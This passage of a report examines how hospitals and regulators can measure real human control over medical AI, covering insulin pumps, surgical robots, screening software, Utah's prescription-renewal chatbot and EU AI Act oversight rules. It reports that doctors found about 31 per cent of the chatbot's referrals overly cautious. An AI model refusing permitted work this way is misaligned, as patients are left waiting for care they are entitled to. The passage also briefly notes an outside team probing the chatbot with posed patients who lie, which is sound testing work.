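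Most of these steps can be tested separately. In a bench test, engineers can clamp a pump's tube and measure how long the alarm takes to sound at different delivery rates. Alarm logs show how long users take to respond at night. A nurse can show patients a screen like the one at 02:50, ask what they would do, and count how many would inject insulin with a pen. The nurse can also check that each patient has a pen with unexpired insulin.

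Testing the whole chain is harder, because nobody should block a sleeping patient's pump outside a closely supervised study. Control can be weak even when each step gives good results. If the steps are independent, and the alarm sounds in time in 95 per cent of blockages, 80 per cent of users wake, and 90 per cent of those who wake do the right thing, only 68 per cent of blockages end in a successful takeover.

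The clinic controls slower problems. Suppose it sets the background dose slightly too high, and a patient has mild low glucose most nights. The pump corrects each episode, so the patient may not report anything. At the next quarterly review, the clinician could notice how much time the patient spent with low glucose or how often the pump suspended insulin. That could be almost three months after the problem began, or longer if the pump failed to upload its data. The clinician could also blame the wrong cause if nobody recorded the patient's exercise or illness.

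Gaube and colleagues filled in the template to test whether it was practical, and their completed version contains no measured alarm or takeover times. But it makes gaps easy to find, because an inspector can go through the entries and ask for a number for each one.

### Surgical robots

Ficuciello and co-workers (2019), whose work Hille and colleagues summarise, argue that the form of control over a surgical robot changes with its level of autonomy. Surgeons steer most current robots directly. The instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements, so she notices and corrects a mistake much as she would in ordinary surgery. An inspector can measure the delay between her hand and the instrument, and check that the instrument stops when she lets go.

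If the robot carries out part of the operation itself, such as stitching two ends of bowel together, the surgeon watches and intervenes if needed. Her control can be measured by the time from the first misplaced stitch to her stopping the robot, and by the share of cases in which she completes the join safely by hand. A simulator could make the robot drift off course in fewer than half of sessions, at an unpredictable moment, so that she can't just wait for the fault. As with detection rates, she would have to succeed 29 times out of 29 to demonstrate a success rate above 90 per cent.

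At a higher level of autonomy, the robot generates several strategies and the surgeon selects one. This resembles case-by-case review, but the list limits her choices. If every proposed route passes too close to an artery, choosing the least bad one doesn't give her effective control. She needs the option to reject them all and a practical way to continue without them. A test should include some lists that contain no acceptable strategy.

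A surgeon's skill at one level of automation is weak evidence of her skill at another. She may have steered a robot through hundreds of operations without ever having to interrupt a robot that was working by itself. If the robot does most of the stitching for several years, she may also become worse at completing a join by hand, so a hospital would have to repeat the takeover test.

A robot that stops when it gets no answer can also be unsafe. Stopping does little harm while the surgeon considers her next movement, but it may do great harm if a vessel is bleeding. Liu and Xu would restrict AI to a supporting role in high-risk tasks such as controlling surgical robots, with a person making the final decision. That rule is clear when there is time to decide, but it conflicts with the suggestion, discussed earlier, that the robot should proceed by itself in some emergencies.

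Ficuciello and co-workers also hold that the duty to prevent harm belongs to people and can't pass to the robot. They would divide it among doctors, other staff, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers according to their competence. This division fits the measurements above, since the surgeon can't shorten a delay that the engineers built into the machine.

### Screening results without a specialist

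When software issues a normal screening result by itself, as Vara's does for some mammograms, nothing alerts anyone if it misses a disease. Control then depends almost entirely on limits on the software and on checking its results in bulk.

For more than a decade, Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has let software clear retinal photographs that show no disease, while people grade the rest. In England, NHS clinics have used a program called DERM to assess skin lesions in patients referred with suspected cancer. At first, dermatologists re-checked the lesions that DERM cleared. In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for a limited period while clinics collected more evidence.

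Having specialists re-check all the cases the software clears for a time is a sensible way to begin. It protects patients while it lasts and produces an estimate of how many diseased patients the software misses. But the estimate applies only to the software, cameras and patients of that period. When the full re-check ends, the programme has to keep re-checking a sample, or a drop in performance will go unnoticed.

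How quickly a programme notices a rise in errors depends on how many results it re-checks and how much evidence it requires before acting. Suppose software issues 5,000 normal results a week, of which 0.5 per cent are wrong. Experts re-check 100 of them each week, and the programme investigates if they find at least 4 errors. A new camera then raises the share of wrong results to 2 per cent. On average, it would take about seven weeks for a weekly sample to contain at least 4 errors, and by then the software would have wrongly cleared more than 500 additional patients.

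If the programme investigated after 3 errors instead, it would notice in about three weeks, by which time about 230 additional patients would have been affected. It would also investigate needlessly about once every 16 months, rather than once every 11 years under the stricter rule. Most programmes would probably accept that, since a needless investigation does much less harm than four more weeks of wrong results. A programme that waited for missed patients to develop symptoms would take far longer to notice under any rule.

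A programme can also insert old photographs with known disease and count how many the software clears. This test deceives nobody, unlike planting errors for human reviewers, and the programme can run it every night and after each update. It quickly shows that something has broken, but if the programme always uses the same photographs, it will miss a problem that affects only a new camera or a new group of patients.

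### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials describe it as the first American programme in which an AI system may legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. The chatbot confirms the existing prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment is working. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.

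The state doesn't allow the system to start a new drug or change a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 permitted drugs that excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the trial lasts 12 months, the company reports monthly how often doctors agreed with the system, and the state can end the arrangement at any time.

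According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system must refer a request to a doctor if the request falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. A limit based on a drug's name is easy to test and hard to get around, but a rule about clinical complexity is harder to test because the system itself has to identify which requests are complex.

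Human review decreases in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check only random samples. Accounts of the numbers differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and the pharmacy benefit company Healthesystems report that doctors review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the advance review covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase.

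If doctors reviewed 250 patients and found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent (the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence). With about 190 drugs on the list, they would review an average of little more than one patient per drug. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in every drug class would come much closer to showing that the system is safe for each kind of medicine. In the second phase, if no dangerous errors were found, reviewing all 1,000 patients would put the upper limit at 0.3 per cent, while reviewing a 10 per cent sample would put it at about 3 per cent.

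A doctor's review in the second phase also serves a different purpose, since the patient may already have the tablets. To show that the review still provides control, the company would have to measure how long doctors take to review a renewal and how often they cancel a wrong one before the patient takes the first dose.

### Agreement between doctors and the chatbot

The state published results from the first five months in May, when doctors were still reviewing every request. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The system declined to renew in the remaining 28 per cent, and doctors considered 31 per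 cent of these referrals overly cautious.

Of the 72 renewals recommended per 100 requests, doctors initially questioned about 6, and in about 2 cases neither doctor approved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had earlier reported, after about three months, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that the company had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own doctors.

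The 97 per cent figure is also less informative than the 91 per cent figure, because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, nobody looked again. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a blinded second doctor.

The slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* also report that the reviewing doctors agreed with the system about as often as with each other. That would be true if the system were as good as a doctor, but it could also happen if the doctors tended to accept whatever the system recommended, or if they and the system lacked the same information. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could help distinguish between these explanations if its reviewers have more information than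 the company's doctors had.

Missing information is a serious concern because the system can rely on a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, without the patient's full medical record. Suppose a hospital stopped a man's blood pressure tablets last month because his kidneys were failing, but the old prescription still appears active. If he doesn't tell the chatbot that the tablets were stopped, the conversation looks normal, and a doctor who reads only the conversation will make the same mistake as the system and approve the renewal.

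The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the full record but recommended encouraging it instead. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, that the list already leaves out the drugs for which the record matters most, and that ordinary renewals often rely on equally little information. It conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the trial is about. Part of its argument will no longer hold once the trial phases out the doctors' review of every renewal, as it is supposed to, because the Office counted that review among the safeguards.

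The same difficulty arose in April, when 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce declined, saying that a licensed doctor was reviewing each decision. That was a good reply about the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about renewals without such review. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The trial was still in its first phase in August.

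Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests, given how many referrals doctors found overly cautious. This would help patients who now wait needlessly, but it would also make wrong renewals more likely unless the system became better at distinguishing requests that should be approved from those that shouldn't. The agreement rates measured before the adjustment would therefore no longer apply.

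### Testing the limits themselves

The list of permitted drugs shows how a limit can fail even when it is easy to enforce. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the trial began and removed several drugs, but it still included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the drug. The mistake was in the list people had set, so no measurement of the software would have revealed it.

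For drugs such as apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, the Office proposed that the system ask a fixed set of questions before each renewal, covering unusual bruising, blood in the urine, recent aspirin use, planned operations and similar risks. A single "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The system would also require regular visits to a doctor and up-to-date laboratory results.

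This rule is much easier to verify than a general instruction to refer complex cases. Testers could pose as patients and report each warning sign in turn, sometimes in vague terms such as "my gums bleed a little when I brush my teeth". The share of these conversations that reach a doctor directly measures how well the limit works. Testers should also pose as patients who want the drug badly enough to lie. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses against deliberate misuse, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

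### Sampling, limits and signatures

The cases differ most in how long a person has to intervene before an error does harm.

| System | Time before an error does harm | Who can intervene | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot working by itself | Seconds | Surgeon | Simulated takeover |
| Insulin delivery | Minutes to hours | Patient or carer | Timed faults and alarm logs |
| Prescription renewal | Days to months | Pharmacist, patient or doctor | Posed patients and sampled renewals |
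| Normal screening result | Months to years | Whoever re-checks the result | Sampled normal results |

Sampling suits slower systems, where an expert can still find an error and call the patient back. It is of little use for a robot that can cut an artery in a second, because the harm is done before anyone reviews the recording. Control over such a robot has to come from limits on its movements and the surgeon's tested ability to take over.

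A signature on every case is often weaker evidence of human control than a review of a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that in ordinary practice a covering doctor often approves renewal requests from a queue with little individual review, though precise figures are lacking. Utah's agreement with Doctronic even shields doctors from professional discipline if their only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber.

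Suppose doctors at one clinic sign all 20,000 of its renewals in a year. At a second clinic, software issues the same number, and pharmacists check a random 1,000 against the patients' full records and find that 5 were wrong. The first clinic can't estimate its error rate from the signatures alone, but the second can estimate that about 0.5 per cent of its renewals were wrong (confidence interval 0.2 to 1.2 per cent), or roughly 100 in the year.

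But the pharmacists found only 5 of those 100 errors, so the other 95 went uncorrected. Sampling measures a system's errors but doesn't remove most of them. It protects patients only if someone acts on the results, for example by taking a drug off the list or suspending the software. A careful doctor who reviewed every renewal might have stopped most of the 100 errors, though she would have needed an audit to prove it.

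Sampling also works badly for rare disasters. If one renewal in 10,000 is lethal, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Sampling can also miss errors concentrated in a small group, such as patients who answer in a language the system handles poorly, unless the clinic deliberately samples more of them. And if the experts see only the information the system had, they will repeat its mistakes however many cases they read.

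Limits are good evidence of human control when the system can check them reliably, as with a drug's name or a maximum dose. They are weak evidence when the system has to identify unusual cases, because it often detects no problem in the cases it misinterprets.

Reviewing each case is still better for some decisions. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors reviewing each dose would have stopped most of the unsafe ones, while checking a sample the next morning would have been too late to stop any. But a hospital or state can use different arrangements for different decisions. Utah could check only a sample of the chatbot's renewals of a low-risk tablet against full medical records, and have a doctor with those records and enough time review each request for apixaban.

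## Who has to check control, and what proof do regulators ask for?

European law will require providers of medical AI to build systems that people can oversee, and hospitals to assign suitable people to oversee them. But the law's article on human oversight doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. A hospital that wants this measured has to choose carefully who does it. In Utah, for example, the first figures on the prescription chatbot came from reviews by the company's own doctors.

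### Five possible evaluators

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, someone studies many outputs together and changes the software or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. They give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand that a model be retrained.

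The people in these layers watch the system. They could also help check whether human control works, but each group sees different evidence and has different reasons to prefer a favorable finding.

| Evaluator | Main layer | What they can see | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Real-time | The patient, the output and her own working conditions | She is judging her own work |
| Hospital safety officer | Systemic | Logs, incident reports and audits from one hospital | Their employer chose the system |
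| Provider | Systemic | The software and, often, logs from many hospitals | It sells the system |
| Outside auditor | Compliance | Whatever the hospital or provider agrees to show | The client pays and may not hire them again |
| Regulator | Compliance | The provider's documents and reported incidents | It may have approved the system |

A clinician knows best whether she had time to look at a scan, but she can't count the bleeds she overlooked. A safety officer can commission an audit to count them, although a poor result would embarrass the hospital. The software provider can notice that override rates at one hospital have fallen far below those elsewhere. But the provider benefits when people believe clinicians are in control, because it can then argue that they should have caught its software's errors.

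Regulators can sometimes demand evidence that an auditor could only request. For certain systems built on general-purpose AI models, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises, examine its records, question its staff and appoint independent auditors. Hospitals will mostly remain under national supervision, and medical products that already have their own regulator may too.

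A sensible arrangement would have the safety officer organise the audit, outside experts choose the sample and judge the cases, and the regulator have access to the results and the cases. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, a senior radiologist audits the decisions. She has the necessary expertise but may have signed some of the reports herself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and treats many AI-based medical devices as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the Act's rules on human oversight.

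Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article doesn't define "effectively".

The aim in paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Because experiments have found automation bias, a provider can reasonably foresee that some radiologists will sign reports without searching unflagged scans.

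Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could make the software hide its flags until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, or instruct hospitals to limit the number of scans per shift.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table below illustrates the different kinds of evidence a hospital could use to support each point, though the law doesn't prescribe this evidence.

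| The overseer must be able to | Evidence on paper | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | A manual and a training record | Clinicians' scores when asked about its typical errors |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A slide in the training course | The detection rate for planted errors |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A written explanation of the risk score | The share of clinicians who interpret sample scores correctly |
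| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | A picture of the override button | The time until a correction reaches the treating team |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A written shutdown procedure | A drill that includes the patient's care after the shutdown |

Point (b) requires only awareness. A radiologist could define automation bias correctly and still accept a wrong output an hour later.

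Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article sets no other number for oversight, such as a maximum error rate.

Article 14 therefore sets no minimum detection rate. A single figure for all systems would make little sense, since a missed bleed does far more harm than a clumsy sentence in a discharge letter. But the law could have required providers or hospitals to measure and disclose the rate. Paragraph 1 could be read as already calling for some evidence of results, because oversight arguably isn't effective unless it catches errors, but the wording doesn't clearly require that reading.

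The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties. A hospital must use the system as instructed and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies these duties to software that rules out prostate cancer on some MRI scans without a radiologist. The software sends uncertain scans to manual review. Users must also be able to override the software and send a case to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor, and they should record why. These records would help an auditor find disputed cases, but they wouldn't include cancers that neither the software nor the user suspected.

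Verdicchio and Perin note that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". This gives hospitals a reason to involve a person, but that person's presence alone doesn't establish control.

### When the rules start to apply

Hospitals don't yet have to comply with these AI Act duties. The Omnibus, which amended the Act, has been in force since July 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. The law firm Reed Smith confirms the 2028 deadline for medical devices and that only machinery left the high-risk regime.

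Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but whether that date applies to a public hospital's systems may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority. The exemption could also give providers a reason to delay major improvements, because an improved version would have to meet all the requirements.

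The rules for medical devices may change again. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Such a limit would be hard to justify for human oversight at present, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation doesn't specifically require it. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the Omnibus became law, expected the question of how the two sets of rules fit together to be settled mainly in the revision of the device rules.

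The Omnibus also weakened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge. A hospital can show that it did so with a course timetable, whereas showing that staff knew enough would have called for something closer to a test.

### Guidance and a test with forced errors

The delay in writing technical standards was one reason for postponing the rules. A draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development in December 2025. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with product laws. The Omnibus also lists Articles 14 and 26 as subjects for Commission guidelines, which could explain what effective oversight means in practice.

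Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its future overseers trust it too much. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes if she recognises the problem, marks the dose as wrong and enters the correct one.

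The guide would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real errors. Hospitals would run the test before launch and again as training. Doctors may be more alert during these tests than in live work, because they know they are being tested. The guide sets no pass mark. It suggests 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare, including manuals describing the forced-error mode, but none would record how many forced errors the doctors caught.

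For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action. In its example, a doctor approves each insulin dose before the patient receives it, which would be impossible for a pump that adjusts insulin every few minutes at night. Its advice on records is more widely useful: the system should log both the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. An auditor needs both to calculate a detection rate.

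### The United States and usability testing

BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. It also notes that locally developed risk scores and general-purpose chatbots used in primary care are often unregulated. A device regulator may never ask a hospital for proof of control over those systems.

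*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, reports that the FDA increasingly emphasizes monitoring devices after launch and controlling how providers modify them. Neither practice tests whether clinicians catch a device's errors.

American guidance on medical AI also covers human factors, meaning how people's abilities and a product's design affect its use. Companies study this with usability tests, in which people who resemble the intended users do realistic tasks while observers record their mistakes and later ask why each one happened.

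Suppose a provider invites 15 radiologists to try its bleed detector in a simulated reading room. The provider plants four problems: a bleed that the software doesn't flag, a scan with missing images, a marked image from another patient, and a lost connection to the software. Observers record whether each radiologist notices the problem, what she does, and whether her action works. If 4 of the 15 don't notice that the marked image belongs to another patient, and all 4 say the name was too small to read, the provider can enlarge the name and repeat the test.

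Such a test is good at finding design flaws. A flaw that misleads 10 per cent of users has a 79 per cent chance of misleading at least one of 15 participants. The test is much weaker evidence that nearly all users will succeed. Even if all 15 notice that an image belongs to the wrong patient, the true success rate could be as low as 82 per cent (the lower limit with 95 per cent confidence). As in the experiments described earlier, problems are far more common in the test than at work.

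A usability test can therefore show that the design allows people to exercise control, but not that a particular hospital's radiologists do so. A hospital could repeat the test with its own staff, computers and workload, and might find that an override that took two seconds in the provider's laboratory takes two minutes through the hospital's reporting system.

### Validating the human reviewer

Some authors want regulators to rely less on individual reviewers. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that current oversight depends too heavily on clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call such review "symbolic reassurance". They cite the constraints on clinicians' work and also argue that a single reviewer can't detect some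 harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. An audit of many cases could look for a pattern of such harms if it included enough of these patients.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen propose four conditions for giving the reviewer a real role. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. They overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but separate authority from practical ability and leave out the reviewer's intentions. The separation is useful because a radiologist may be allowed to reject a flag but have no working button to do it, or may have the button but work for a manager who discourages using it.

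The proposal covers a system from purchase to withdrawal, and the same condition calls for different checks at different stages. When buying a system, a hospital could ask how long a proper review takes and whether its rota allows enough time. After launch, it could compare that estimate with the time clinicians actually spend. When withdrawing the system, it could check that staff have the time and skill to do the work without it. Repeated checks would show when a condition was no longer met, but meeting all four conditions wouldn't show that clinicians catch errors.

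Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, treat human review as a safeguard that itself needs validation. Their framework covers AI agents used in drug development and clinical trials, not bedside care. Users first assess how risky a system would be without safeguards, including what it could do if its safeguards failed. They then specify human review as one of the safeguards, test it as part of the workflow, and assess the remaining risk.

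This order prevents a circular argument in which a hospital calls a system low-risk because a clinician reviews its output, then skips testing the review because the system is low-risk. Suppose software puts a serious error in 5 of every 100 drafts. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of these errors, 1 remains per 100 signed notes, but if they catch 30 per cent, 3.5 remain. The hospital can't tell which figure is closer to its own without measuring the detection rate.

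Most of the people who wrote the framework work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, companies with an interest in how regulators treat such agents. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions with it. But the principle doesn't depend on the rest of the framework. Hospitals already expect evidence that an alarm sounds when it should, and it is reasonable to expect similar evidence for a human reviewer on whom patients' safety depends.

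### Liability without the means to control

A clinician can be held responsible for an error she had little chance of catching. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that a physician might be held responsible as the final decision-maker, since people expect her to verify the AI's output. Hospitals may share liability if they use untested tools or fail to train staff, and developers may be liable for flawed software. Courts would divide the blame differently depending on the country and the case. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants were unsure whether responsibility would fall on the clinician, the hospital, the developer, the regulator or the wider system.

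Suppose a provider updates its bleed detector on Monday, and the new version misses more thin bleeds. The provider mentions this in a release note, but the hospital doesn't pass the note on to its radiologists. On Thursday night, a radiologist with 60 scans waiting reports an unflagged scan as normal, although it shows a thin bleed. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug and gets worse.

The radiologist's signature is the easiest fact to prove, but *Beyond Automation* argues that a final signature shouldn't by itself determine who is responsible. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers document the software's limits and validate updates, hospitals train staff and monitor the system, and clinicians interpret the output for the individual patient. By this standard, the provider disclosed the weakness but may have released a poor update, and the hospital failed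 to warn its staff. The radiologist remains responsible for how she read the scan, but not for knowing about a change nobody told her about.

The best argument for holding clinicians liable is that it gives them a reason to look carefully. They are also often the last people who can prevent the harm. But the threat of liability doesn't give the radiologist more time or make her aware of the update. It may also lead her to follow the software whenever she is unsure, if she thinks a court would judge a mistaken override more harshly than a mistaken acceptance. If hospitals and providers share the liability, those who can change the rota and the software also have a reason to improve oversight. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that emerging liability models favour shared responsibility of this kind.

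Measured detection rates could make such cases fairer. If the radiologist's colleagues, working under the same conditions, catch 9 out of 10 similar bleeds, she may have been careless, but if they catch only 2, the fault probably lies in the conditions. A hospital that measures a low rate creates evidence against itself, however, so it may prefer not to measure. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating the failure to check as a fault in itself, and by giving hospitals credit for acting promptly on a bad result.

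### Two evidence files

Suppose a hospital has to convince a regulator that its 40 radiologists control a bleed detector. It could submit documented procedures or performance results.

| Question | Procedures file | Performance file |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | A protocol and rota name a radiologist for every shift | No information |
| Do radiologists know the software's weaknesses? | All 40 have training certificates | 34 of 40 could name its three commonest errors |
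| Can they correct it? | The manual describes how to reject a flag | In 20 trials, corrections reached the stroke team in a median of 4 minutes |
| Do they catch its errors? | Every report has a signature | In 3,000 re-read scans, they caught 27 of 36 missed bleeds and 141 of 150 false alarms |
| Can they work without it? | There is a written plan for failures | In a two-hour drill, 1 of 25 urgent scans waited too long |

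The hospital could produce the same procedures file even if its radiologists never searched an unflagged scan. The file would still look complete and cover much of what Articles 14 and 26 require on paper.

The results in the performance file are worse, but they support a more precise claim. The radiologists caught 168 of the software's 186 errors of both kinds (90 per cent), but only 75 per cent of its missed bleeds (confidence interval 59 to 86 per cent), which matter more. If the hospital reads 30,000 scans a year, about 90 bleeds may get past both the software and the radiologists. The regulator would also have to ask how many of these bleeds were large enough to affect treatment.

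The procedures file is still useful. If the detection rate falls next year, the rota and training records may help explain why. The performance file doesn't identify who has to fix the problem, and it can't show how many bleeds the radiologists would have found without the software.

A hospital can prepare the procedures file and the results of a usability test and a forced-error test before launch. It can obtain most of the performance results only after clinicians start using the system. A regulator could therefore approve the system on the pre-launch evidence and require the performance results within a year. Re-reading 3,000 scans at five minutes each would take 250 hours of expert time, which may be reasonable for software that influences stroke treatment but not for software that corrects spelling in letters.

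Small hospitals would need a different arrangement, because a clinic that reads 500 scans a year would encounter only about six missed bleeds, too few to estimate a detection rate. It could pool its results with those of similar clinics using the same software version. But the pooled rate could be good even if nobody at one clinic looks at the unflagged scans, so the regulator would also have to test each clinic with a few planted cases.
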